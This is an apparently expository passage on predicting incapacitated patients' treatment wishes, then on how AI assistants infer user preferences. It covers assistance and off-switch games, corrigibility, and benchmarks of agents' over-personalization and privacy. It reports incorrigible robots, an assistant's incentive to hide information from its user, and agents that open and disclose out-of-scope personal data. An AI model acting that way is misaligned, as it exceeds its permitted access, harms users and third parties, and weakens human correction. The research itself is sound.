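If surrogates are hardly more accurate than the common answer, a computer that gives that answer might match them. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested this with a crude rule based on American survey data. In one of the surveys, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it.

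The rule used no information about the individual patient, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier and involved familiar conditions such as coma. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because many scenarios gave no numerical odds, so the researchers had to decide how the rule should treat words like "unlikely". Even so, it shows that surrogates needed little knowledge of the patient to do as well as they did in these cases.

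Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed the idea in 2014 as the *Patient Preference Predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey a large number of people about what they would want in various medical situations, and record characteristics that tend to go with their answers, such as age, education and religion. A statistical model could then estimate the likelihood that an incapacitated patient with given characteristics would want a treatment.

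In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) report what they call the first proof of concept for predicting patients' preferences with machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing to try to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another added the kind of information found in medical records, and a third had richer information about personal preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' wishes more accurately than their own partners did.

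The result for partners is more informative than the 70.6%, because partners and models predicted the same people's answers to the same question. Even the model given only demographic facts did better than the partners. As in the stroke study, how impressive 70.6% is depends on how many participants gave the more common answer.

### A predictor trained on one person

Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 to use the patient's own records instead. Developers would build their Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, by *fine-tuning* a language model (training it further) on text by or about one patient. This text might include emails, blog posts, medical records, transcribed conversations with doctors, or answers to questions about treatment that the patient gave while well. Developers could give a health questionnaire more influence than a shopping history by training the model on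 it more times.

The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want and how they would want others to make the decision, for example how much to involve the family. It would also estimate how certain and strong these preferences were. In the case of S, it might predict from her own writing that she would probably want tube feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

By April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished a full prototype, so the evidence comes from related systems. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, trained an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to speak for them. The five scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to a final illness in which relatives disagreed about CPR. The agent and the participants agreed on 86.7% of decisions. That is much higher than 68%, but the study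 covered only 75 decisions. The participants had also told the agent their preferences, so the study mostly tested whether it could apply wishes that someone had just explained, which is easier than inferring them from ten years of email.

In another test, Nolan and colleagues gave language models 50 scenarios with simulated patients. *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* reports that three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable, but 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. The gap is small, but it hints at a worrying tendency to give sensible advice that could be for anybody.

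Earp and colleagues are most hopeful about a study that simulated 1,052 real people from two-hour interviews about their lives. The simulations reproduced the people's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that around 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But like the 95% figure for Twitter users, this 85% is a ratio. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the simulations would have been right 68% of the time, the same as the surrogates in the 2006 review.

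### Objections to predicting patients

#### Whose reasons?

Earp and colleagues attribute to John a strong form of the philosopher's objection to Rid and Wendler's predictor. On this view, respecting S means deciding only on considerations she would have taken into account herself. If S had refused tube feeding, her reason would not have been that most women her age refuse it. A decision that relies on that statistic therefore fails to respect her, even if it matches what she wanted.

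The argument doesn't separate S's reasons for her decision from the evidence other people can use to predict it. The statistic is evidence of what she would decide for her own reasons, as is her husband's memory of a remark at dinner. Using the statistic doesn't imply that she would refuse because others do. Still, a purely demographic model makes the same prediction for two women of the same age and education, however different their values.

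The P4 addresses this difficulty by using material from the patient, and it could show its evidence. Earp and colleagues imagine it citing an email in which a patient, John, told his friend Jack that he would never want to live like Jack's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. The family could find the email and argue about what John meant.

But Starke and Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, warned that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the views most common in its original training text. It would then give the population's answer while appearing to give John's. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on how developers fine-tune the model and that only tests can settle it. That is fair, but until someone runs those tests, a family could not tell whether an answer reflected John's views or the population's.

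*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if John's writings reveal his wishes, his family can read them and needs no predictor, and if they don't, the predictor has no evidence to use. This overlooks the common middle case, in which the evidence is faint hints spread over thousands of messages, but a prediction would also be hardest to check in that case.

Population data also raise a fairness problem. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and links this to historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on such orders could mistake distrust of hospitals for a wish to be resuscitated.

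#### Patients who would not want a prediction

Mainz argues that people care about how others decide for them as well as what they decide. If respect for autonomy covers these *process preferences*, and a patient would have hated having an algorithm guess her wishes, using one wrongs her even when it guesses correctly.

Earp and colleagues accept that patients' preferences about how decisions are made matter, and would have the P4 predict those too. This works for a question such as how much say the family should have. It is circular for a patient who objects to prediction, since the hospital would have to use the method to learn that it should not have used it. A better solution, which Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007, is to let people state in an advance directive whether they would prefer a surrogate or a predictor. Many would probably accept the predictor. *Surrogate Perspectives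 on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that earlier research found strong support among patients, but that support does not bind a patient who objects.

#### Private writings

A P4 requires text that the patient wrote mostly for other people, and the patient can no longer consent to its use. Berger asks who should have access to this text, and whether the aim of making a more individual decision justifies searching a patient's private correspondence.

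Earp and colleagues answer that patients would ideally choose in advance which sources the model may use. If a patient has not chosen, a surrogate could consent for them, or the model could use only what the patient had published. The model could also run on a local computer, so that no data would go to another company.

These measures protect the patient better than they protect people mentioned in the patient's email. John's email is good evidence of his wishes because it describes what a stroke did to Jack's father. John can agree to share his own views, but Jack's father has not agreed to share his medical details, which enter the model even if the model never leaves the hospital.

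Such writing may also be unreliable. Critics of the P4 point out that people curate how they appear on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that people do the same in formal care planning, where they may play up religious or family values in front of relatives. This is a good defence of the P4 against its rivals, but it doesn't show that social media posts are reliable.

#### Accuracy and authority

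If a predictor became clearly more accurate than relatives, it would be better at the factual half of substituted judgment, but this would not establish who should decide. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that a distressed family would find it hard to resist a number that looks like the answer. Rahimzadeh adds that relatives who disagreed might feel they had to prove the machine wrong.

Earp and colleagues would keep the P4 optional, treat its output as one piece of evidence, and leave responsibility with the humans. They say a prediction that contradicts a surrogate could prompt the surrogate to notice that their own fears or finances were influencing the decision, but they acknowledge that it could also add to the surrogate's strain.

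Surrogates seem to want roughly this arrangement. In interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions, 21 supported a predictor, while the other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. But a recurring view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. That view is hard to reconcile with substituted judgment, which gives surrogates authority largely so that they can carry out the patient's wishes. Some interviewees also feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

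How accurate a predictor needs to be depends on its role. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a predictor that challenges surrogates or settles their disputes should demonstrably outperform them. In 2024, Earp and colleagues thought that a P4 need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates to be useful. Two years later, they still argued that one that was only as accurate as surrogates could help patients who have no surrogate, but conceded that the case for a P4 is strongest if it is significantly more accurate.

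Accuracy is also hard to define. Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues chose the second. They think that if a patient with a morbid fear of needles would have refused a life-saving intravenous drug, doctors should not treat that fear as the patient's considered wish. But the studies score predictions against what people say they would choose, so a predictor that discounted the fear would score worse than one that reproduced it.

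### What carries over to assistants

Being close to someone is weaker evidence of knowing what they want than it seems. An assistant that is unsure what a man would like for his birthday might message his wife or search her emails for clues. But what it learns may partly reflect her own taste, and the Swiss partners showed that living with someone does not guarantee knowing what they would choose. The stroke study suggests that developers could compare an assistant's guesses with the answer most people would want, and count how often it recognizes the users who want something else.

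Advance permission is easy to apply to AI assistants, and they can get it more easily than hospitals can. A hospital often discovers that it needs to read a patient's email when it is too late to ask, whereas an assistant can ask its user on the first day which records it may use and for what.

The medical justification for guessing does not carry over to AI assistants. S's husband has to guess because nobody can ask S, and her doctors must either continue the feeding or stop it. Most people who use an assistant can say in a few seconds whether they want the steakhouse. Even a predictor that was right 85% of the time would be a poor substitute for their answer and a poor reason to read a friend's messages. An assistant also cannot use the best-interests standard, since the man whose doctor has told him to eat fish can decide for himself.

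An assistant also finds out about many of its mistakes, because the user can complain, cancel the reservation or correct the draft, while a patient who dies after doctors withdraw treatment cannot. An ordinary user comes closest to S's position when they are out of reach for a while, such as on a six-hour flight. But they can answer a message once the plane lands, and the choice of restaurant can usually wait until then.

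## When to look further, when to ask and when to stop

An assistant that has found a heavy-metal concert receipt in its user's mail has four options. It can act on its guess and suggest another metal concert, give a neutral answer such as a list of popular events nearby, ask the user whether they like metal, or look for more evidence, such as the date of the brother's birthday. Unlike a surrogate in a hospital, most assistants can ask, so they need a way to decide when asking is better than searching further.

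The best choice depends on how likely each outcome is and how much good or harm it would do. Suppose a metal suggestion is worth 10 if the user is a fan and −10 if not, while a neutral suggestion is worth 0 either way. Given the receipt, the probability that the user is a fan is 44%, so suggesting metal is worth about −1.2 on average (44% of 10, minus 56% of 10). If the assistant has to answer immediately, it should make the neutral suggestion.

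### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an assistant can expect to do if it learns something before it chooses:

value of information = expected value of the best action after learning − expected value of the best action now

The information is worth seeking only if this value exceeds everything it costs, including costs to people other than the user.

In the concert example, the best action now is the neutral list, worth 0. If the assistant asks, 44% of users with such a receipt will say they like metal and get a suggestion worth 10, and the rest will get the neutral list. Asking is therefore worth 4.4 on average, or 3.4 if we subtract 1 for the interruption.

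Checking the brother's birthday is a weaker substitute. For about a third of users with a receipt, the birthday falls near the concert. That lowers the probability that the user is a fan to 14%, so the assistant keeps to the neutral list. For the other two thirds, the probability rises to 59%, and a metal suggestion is worth 1.7. On average, the check is worth about 1.2, before subtracting any harm to the brother. Checking the user's own listening history is worth 3.4 because it separates fans from non-fans more sharply.

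| What the assistant does | A question costs 1 | A question costs 4 | The user is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests metal | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Gives the neutral list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks the user | 3.4 | 0.4 | not possible |
| Checks the birthday, then chooses | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Checks the listening history, then chooses | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The last two rows leave out the burden of looking. The burden of a question might be 4 if it interrupts a meeting or is the tenth that day. In that case, even the birthday is a better source than the user. If the user is unreachable and the choice can't wait, the assistant can rely only on its clues.

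When the nuisance of a question is only 1, checking the birthday first gains nothing, because the assistant should ask either way. If the birthday is near the concert, a question is worth 1.4, which slightly outweighs the nuisance. If it isn't, asking is worth 4.9 after subtracting the nuisance, compared with 1.7 for suggesting metal straight away. When the nuisance is 2, checking the birthday becomes slightly useful, because the assistant can skip the question for the third of users whose brother's birthday is near the concert. That gains about 0.2 per user.

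Once the assistant has checked the listening history, it also has no reason to check the birthday, even if it can't reach the user. A user who has been playing metal is probably a fan even if their birthday is near the concert (a 59% chance), and a user who hasn't is probably not a fan even if their birthday isn't near the concert (a 14% chance of being one). These figures assume that birthdays and listening are unrelated among fans and among non-fans. In general, an assistant should stop looking when nothing it could find would change what it does.

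Higher stakes favour asking. Suppose the assistant might buy a non-refundable ticket, worth −50 to someone who doesn't want it. Knowing the user's birthday is then worth nothing, because a 59% chance that the user wants the ticket is far too low to justify buying it. The value of the listening history falls from 3.4 to 1.2. Asking is still worth 4.4, since a truthful answer keeps the assistant from buying a ticket the user doesn't want.

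The calculation should also include any harm to the brother. If his birthday is in the user's calendar, reading it probably does him very little harm. Searching his messages for what he thought of the concert could easily harm him by more than the 1.2 the user might gain, even if a gain to the user can make up for a harm to him.

### Assistance games

The idea that uncertainty is a reason to ask has a formal basis in what are now called *assistance games*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, which depends on what the human wants. The human knows what that is, while the robot starts with only a prior about it. If the robot learns that somebody wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch them coffee, not want coffee itself.

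Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person gains from being understood, so she may act partly to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that saw this would overestimate how much she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but the robot correctly infers that she has almost no preference.

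Most of what an assistant finds in an inbox wasn't meant to show it what the user wants. The user who bought the concert tickets wasn't thinking about what a program would infer from the receipt. But when people answer a question, they choose their answer to inform whoever asked, which is a good reason for the assistant to give that answer more weight than what it finds in the inbox.

*The Off-Switch Game*, a second paper by the same four researchers (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), considers when a robot should let a person stop it. In the game, the robot has a plan that may be good or bad for the person. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it. If she stops the plan exactly when it is bad for her, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure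 whether the plan is good or bad.

The gain from waiting is the smaller of what the robot would lose by never acting and what it would lose by always acting. In the concert example, these losses are 4.4 and 5.6, so the gain is 4.4, which equals the value of asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their result parallels a theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice. The theorem holds because whoever receives the information can always ignore it.

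In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but developers can't simply make an assistant as unsure as possible, because an underconfident robot gets little done.

### When the reason to ask disappears

The off-switch result depends on the person making good decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In the concert example, too, if users gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking would be worth 3.4 before subtracting the nuisance of being asked, no more than reading their listening history. At 44%, it would be worth nothing. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds a similar pattern in other games. The agent typically asks more as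 it becomes less certain, but never prefers to ask a human who is more likely to be wrong than right.

This result is a problem for assistants that infer their users' weaknesses. If an assistant concludes that a man is weak-willed about dessert, it has less reason to ask him whether he wants any. But his behaviour alone can't establish that he is weak-willed, so the assistant might overrule him because of its own mistake.

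*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of how badly such mistakes can turn out. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it values the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty robot expects to gain from the risky action whatever the human wants, so no instruction, even one to stop, gives it a reason to hold back. Faulty robots cause the loss of 50 in 5% of all games. Since no game is worth more than 2, no strategy by the human can bring the average above zero.

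The average rises to 0.9 if the robot has a fixed rule to stop when told, whatever its estimates. The rule fails if the robot can avoid reaching the point where it would receive the instruction. Still, the example supports rules such as Google's requirement that Spark ask for confirmation before a purchase, because an assistant that relied on its own estimates to decide when to ask would not ask when it was confident but wrong.

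A penalty for asking can also remove the incentive, as it does in the concert example once the penalty exceeds 4.4. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main off-switch results hold only if human feedback carries no penalty. The paper itself drops a different assumption, that the human knows everything the robot knows.

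In the paper's main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

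All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks for permission without saying which code it has, the user does best to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to 1.75. Asking less is better here because the user can't tell which code she is agreeing to run.

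But it would be better still for the assistant to tell her which code it had, because she could then approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. An assistant should therefore include what it knows in its question. "I found a receipt for a metal concert. Was it for you?" lets the user mention the brother, while "Would you like some concert suggestions?" doesn't.

Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that observes everything its user observes never needs to defer to her. No real assistant has that much information, since it can't observe her wishes directly, but one that had read all her mail and messages might wrongly judge that it came close. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. If the robot had other sources, it might have an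 incentive to consult those instead of her and then decide for itself. Wider access to a user's records can therefore improve an assistant's guesses while weakening its reason to check them with the user.

An assistant may even have a reason to hide things from its user. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds that when a human decides based only on immediate rewards, the assistant's best response can be to interfere with what she sees to learn what she prefers, for example by hiding the dessert menu. The paper proves that this incentive disappears if she can communicate her preferences to the assistant, which is another argument for letting people state their wishes and taking them seriously.

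All of this assumes that the user already has a definite wish. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that some values have no common measure, in which case the single reward function that the assistant tries to estimate in an assistance game doesn't exist. A woman who must choose between her father's birthday and a close friend's wedding may not have a hidden ranking of the two, and then reading more of her messages would not reveal one. Asking her might still help, because she may decide as she answers.

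Assistance games are also hard to compute. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that scaled the approach to the building game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. But according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), exact planning of this kind is still too slow for an assistant to do while it works with somebody. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that assistance games need additions for everyday use, such as the cost and timing of interruptions and what the assistant is allowed to observe.

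### Whether language models notice what they don't know

A language model does not normally do this arithmetic before it replies, so only tests can show whether it asks at the right times. It has to recognize that it lacks an answer before it can ask well.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta and two American universities, tests this among many other skills. Its 200 artificial users, built from more than a million anonymized records of social media activity, have posts, messages, chatbot sessions and calendars. One task requires a personal fact that the user has never shared anywhere. Searching can't help, so an assistant should ask for the fact or do without it rather than make one up.

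On tasks that asked for information missing from the user's history, GPT-5.5 scored 89.0% when it had the whole history in front of it, but only 65.9% when it worked as an agent that searched the files. The agent scored lower even though it used about 229,000 tokens on each of these tasks, compared with an average of 132,000 across the benchmark. Searching doesn't always lead to a low score, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.0% as a search agent. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 47.0% even with the whole history. These figures measure whether a system invents facts, not how often it would ask a useful question about an ambiguous request.

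In some of the benchmark's tests, the system received a user's history but no request, and had to decide whether to send a message. It should send one if, for example, the user is asking about a train to Newark when their calendar shows a flight from New York's JFK airport. No system scored above 12.5% on preventing mistakes like this. When there was nothing worth saying, scores for staying silent ranged from 42.5% to 89.4%. GPT-5.5 with the full history did poorly on both, scoring 12.5% for preventing mistakes and 47.2% for staying silent.

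### When more information makes the answer worse

Information that takes no effort to get can't hurt someone who is able to ignore it. But language models often fail to ignore what they know about a user, so extra information can make their answers worse even if nobody minds them having it.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) tested six language models with and without a memory of the user's past conversations. Its 1,700 questions check whether a model brings up irrelevant memories, agrees with the user when it shouldn't, or keeps giving similar answers to different questions. One test for irrelevant memories is whether the model mentions cooking when a user who often talks about it asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Every model scored lower with memory than without it, by 26.2% to 61.1%, whichever memory system it used.

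Part of this drop is inevitable, because a model without memories can't bring them up and so scores nearly 100 on the irrelevant questions however poor its judgment is. The results on agreement are more informative, since a model can give in to a user with or without a memory. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting false statements of fact without a memory, and 39 with the simplest memory system, which retrieves passages similar to the question.

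More elaborate systems, which summarize the user's character or connect events, tended to over-personalize more. Hu and colleagues found two reasons why memory causes trouble. The systems retrieved memories even when none were relevant, and the models then gave those memories more than twice as much attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering or condensing the memories before the model answered improved scores by up to 20%, but the most helpful methods often reduced the model's ability to use what it knew about the user, by up to 8.5%. The questions were artificial and most of the models are now fairly old, so the exact figures may not hold for current products.

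*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models can tell when a preference matters. For each request, a model had to decide whether to ignore a stored preference, use it to support a more general answer or let it dominate the answer. For example, the assistant should ignore a user's preference for music with a strong beat when the user asks for something to fall asleep to.

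| | Correct when it should ignore the preference | Correct when the preference should dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 24% |

The models were bad at ignoring irrelevant preferences, even though their instructions told them to judge whether each preference applied. With three to eight irrelevant preferences present, humans ignored all of them 75% of the time and GPT-5 0% of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, perhaps because they attend more closely to everything they are given. Their results are less clear than that, since Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, did worst when there was only one preference to ignore.

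Feng and colleagues treat a request as a choice among the things the user could have said, much as Jeon and colleagues treat instructions to a robot. The system predicts how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted a known preference to count, and compares that with what they wrote. Someone who wanted to fall asleep to drumming would probably have mentioned drums. On failures from a large commercial assistant, this method raised the share of cases in which the model handled every preference correctly from 48% to 73%, with no further information about the user. Only reminding the model to judge relevance lowered the share to 13%.

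PersonaMem-v3 shows that newer models don't all respond to extra information in the same way. Jiang and colleagues tested models with a user's full history, about 417,000 tokens per question, and again with a memory of a few thousand tokens that the models had written from that history. On three tests of restraint, GPT-5.5 scored higher with the full history (75.4%) than with the short memory (71.0%), but Gemini-3.5-Flash scored lower (57.0% versus 69.9%). With the full history, GPT-5.5 read about 80 times as much text and Gemini more than 100 times as much. Across the whole benchmark, this raised GPT-5.5's score by four points and lowered Gemini's by almost four.

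The form of the memory also mattered. One test measured how often a model still relied on a preference after it had expired, such as an interest in cruises after the trip was over. GPT-5.5 did this in 25.7% of cases with its own short memory and in 51.4% with Mem0, a commercial system that stores separate facts and retrieves the closest matches. A search for relevant facts can easily return one that is on topic but out of date.

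The kind of information also mattered. When Jiang and colleagues removed sensitive events, such as a divorce or an illness, from the full history, restraint improved by 5.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.0 for Gemini. Adding 40 sensitive posts to the short memory lowered restraint by 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively, while adding 40 ordinary posts changed it by less than one point. The short memories didn't reduce what the systems acquired, because each model had to read the whole history to write one. But the results for sensitive posts suggest that an assistant would show slightly more restraint if it never opened them for unrelated requests.

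## What agents collect in practice and what restrains them

If an assistant never opens a message about a user's divorce, that message can't distort its answer about train times. Most early privacy tests checked only what an agent wrote or sent, not what it read. Several studies from 2026 examine *acquisition*, the moment information enters an agent's working context, whether or not the agent later uses or discloses it.

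### Seven kinds of excess

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested what information agents collect, using 1,182 invented cases from 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and social media. In each case, an agent receives a routine request, such as reporting a patient's blood glucose. It has six steps and eight tools for searching records, reading documents, listing files and sending messages. Nobody tries to trick the agent, and it can always complete the task without accessing unnecessary personal information, so any excess it collects comes from its own choices.

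Before running any model, the researchers wrote down each task's *minimum scope*, the smallest set of sources, fields and dates an agent needs to complete it correctly. If a task had several minimal solutions, they allowed all of them. The cases cover seven ways of going beyond this scope.

| What the agent acquires | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated file with an ordinary name | A staff roster that mentions a doctor's slipped disc, when the task concerns a patient's glucose | 217 |
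| An unrelated file with a revealing name | A file of passwords | 158 |
| The same document in another format | A spreadsheet that reveals a client's offshore fund, when the user asked for the written report | 145 |
| Records from the wrong dates | A patient's full history of vital signs, when the user asked for today's | 138 |
| Extra fields | A patient's home address and identity number, when the task needs two laboratory values | 218 |
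| A file with a confidentiality warning | A judge's notes, when the user asked for a review of the case file | 163 |
| Evidence for a sensitive inference | Purchases that suggest a pregnancy, when the task needs only loyalty points and delivery status | 143 |

The main measure is the exposure rate, the share of cases in which a tool returned at least one item the researchers had listed as out of scope. A file counts only if the agent opens it, because seeing its name in a folder does not give the agent its contents.

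All ten models acquired information they didn't need, in 6.77% to 51.95% of cases. The last column of the table gives the rate for the five models that the researchers also tested with a privacy instruction.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exposure rate | With privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.48% | 6.77% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.76% | 15.99% | 9.98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.61% | 29.44% | 16.75% |
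| Qwen3-4B | 71.32% | 10.58% | 6.85% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.53% | 18.36% | |
| Qwen3-30B | 79.95% | 21.07% | |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.76% | 27.75% | |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.70% | 20.56% | 11.77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.46% | 51.95% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.03% | 48.22% | 36.47% |

Models that completed more tasks tended to acquire more information, with a correlation of 0.818 between the two rankings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable agents tend to acquire and leak more, with exceptions. But much of this correlation comes from three small models that completed fewer tasks and acquired little. Among the seven models that completed at least 79% of tasks, the correlation falls to 0.46, which is too weak to establish much with so few models. GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with about 40% of the exposure, so an agent doesn't have to read widely to be good at tasks like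 these.

A user who saw only the agents' answers would miss most of the out-of-scope information they acquired. In 65% of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4 acquired something out of scope, its answer didn't disclose the protected information. For GPT-5.1, the figure was 79%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to check the status of Sarah Kim's loan application. It did, but its search also returned the record of another applicant, Omar Hassan, whose immigration status was unclear. When the researchers then switched off the agent's tools and asked whether any applicant had an unclear immigration status, it named Hassan. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed protected information in response to follow-up questions like this one in 88% of the cases where it had acquired some.

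### Warnings and instructions

In 44 of the cases, the sensitive text carried a marker, such as the word "CONFIDENTIAL" and a ban on sharing. When the researchers asked a follow-up question, five models disclosed protected information more often in these cases than in the rest, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and three disclosed it less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that for most models the marker acts as a cue to engage with the text. The evidence for this is thin, because each of the 44 marked cases shifts the rate by 2.3 points and the marked and unmarked cases involved different tasks. The researchers therefore caution that the comparison can't show what the marker caused.

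A marker inside a document also comes too late to keep an agent from acquiring the information, because the agent has to open the document to see the marker. In marked cases, GPT-5.1 acquired out-of-scope information about as often as in other cases, but disclosed it less often.

Warnings visible before a file is opened could restrain agents earlier, but agents sometimes ignored those too. While reviewing whether a clinical trial complied with its rules, Claude Sonnet 4 opened a file called "confidential_assessment", although the trial's ordinary status record was enough. It read that a participant had wanted to withdraw and that someone had persuaded them to stay.

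The privacy instruction lowered the exposure rate of all five models, but 57% to 76% of the original exposure remained. It told the agent to be "privacy-aware", not to expose listed protected categories such as health and financial records without authorization, and to refuse requests to confirm such records about a named person. This wording mostly concerns what an agent reveals, so the test doesn't show how well a plain instruction to open as little as possible would work. The comparison also doesn't cover how many tasks the agents still completed, so some of the improvement may have come from refusals.

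### When useful context counts as excess

The minimum scope leaves out information that is "only useful for confirmation or extra context". This suits a request for a blood glucose reading, which has one right answer, but works much less well for guessing what somebody wants, which relies on context.

In the concert example, the assistant could make a suggestion without checking the brother's birthday, so the birthday is outside the minimum scope, even though it corrected the guess. Taken strictly, the rule would also exclude the receipt, since an assistant can suggest a concert to someone it knows nothing about. The test of whether a task can be completed "correctly" without an item only works when people agree on what counts as correct.

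Each instruction in these tests specified what the agent should produce, so the agents had hardly anything to infer. The exposure rates therefore don't measure how often an assistant looks too far when it has to infer what a user wants. A model with a low rate might still search a whole inbox when someone asks for "something for Saturday night", and some of the context that a model with a high rate collects might help with that request.

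This objection applies to only some kinds of excess. An agent that opens the spreadsheet behind a report might be checking the figures, as a careful employee would, and old vital signs can show whether today's are unusual. These two kinds make up 24% of the cases. But a file of passwords can't improve an answer about blood glucose, and Omar Hassan's immigration status has no bearing on Sarah Kim's loan.

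A better criterion for inferring wishes would be the value of information minus its burden on the user and others. To test this, researchers would need users whose wishes they knew but the agent didn't. They could then measure how much each additional source improved the agent's guess.

### Where the excess comes from

The agents in *PrivacyPeek* could always make a narrow request, but many everyday tools return more than a task needs. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) followed personal information through each stage of an agent's work, from the user's instruction to the agent's queries, the tools' responses and the final message. It tested seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 62 scenarios about a fictional user, Emma. In one, Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is ill. The assistant needs the manager's contact details and perhaps Emma's meetings,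 but her calendar and email also return a fertility consultation and messages about IVF.

Between 24% and 40% of the final messages disclosed something inappropriate, depending on the model. When Ngong and colleagues counted every stage, they found at least one violation in 82% to 94% of scenarios. Most violations arose in the tools' responses or in Emma's own instructions, which sometimes contained more than the task required, and fewer came from the agents' queries. The higher figures therefore measure violations across the whole system, not how often an agent chose to look too far.

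The violation rates also depend on how the researchers detected violations. For GPT-5, a language model acting as judge found violations in 82% of scenarios, while a keyword search found them in 53%. Ngong and colleagues argue that keyword searches miss violations that depend on context. That is likely, but a judge can also flag harmless information, so a gap this large is a reason to treat the higher figures with care.

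An agent may also share more of the information it has collected than the user intended. In *AgentRaft*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wanted an agent to send an auditor a payment date and amount. The agent also sent the card number and security code. To measure how common this is, they built four agents on GPT-5.1, with 121 functions modelled on real tools. They identified 608 routes by which data could pass from a function that retrieves it to one that sends it to somebody else, and tested each route with five requests. On 347 of the routes (57.07%), at least one request led the agent to send data that the user had not intended to share and the task did not need.

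This happened in 38% of individual requests. That figure is closer to what a user might experience, although Lin and colleagues wrote the requests to test these particular routes. They also report that, in requests where the agent sent too much, 65.42% of the transmitted fields were unnecessary.

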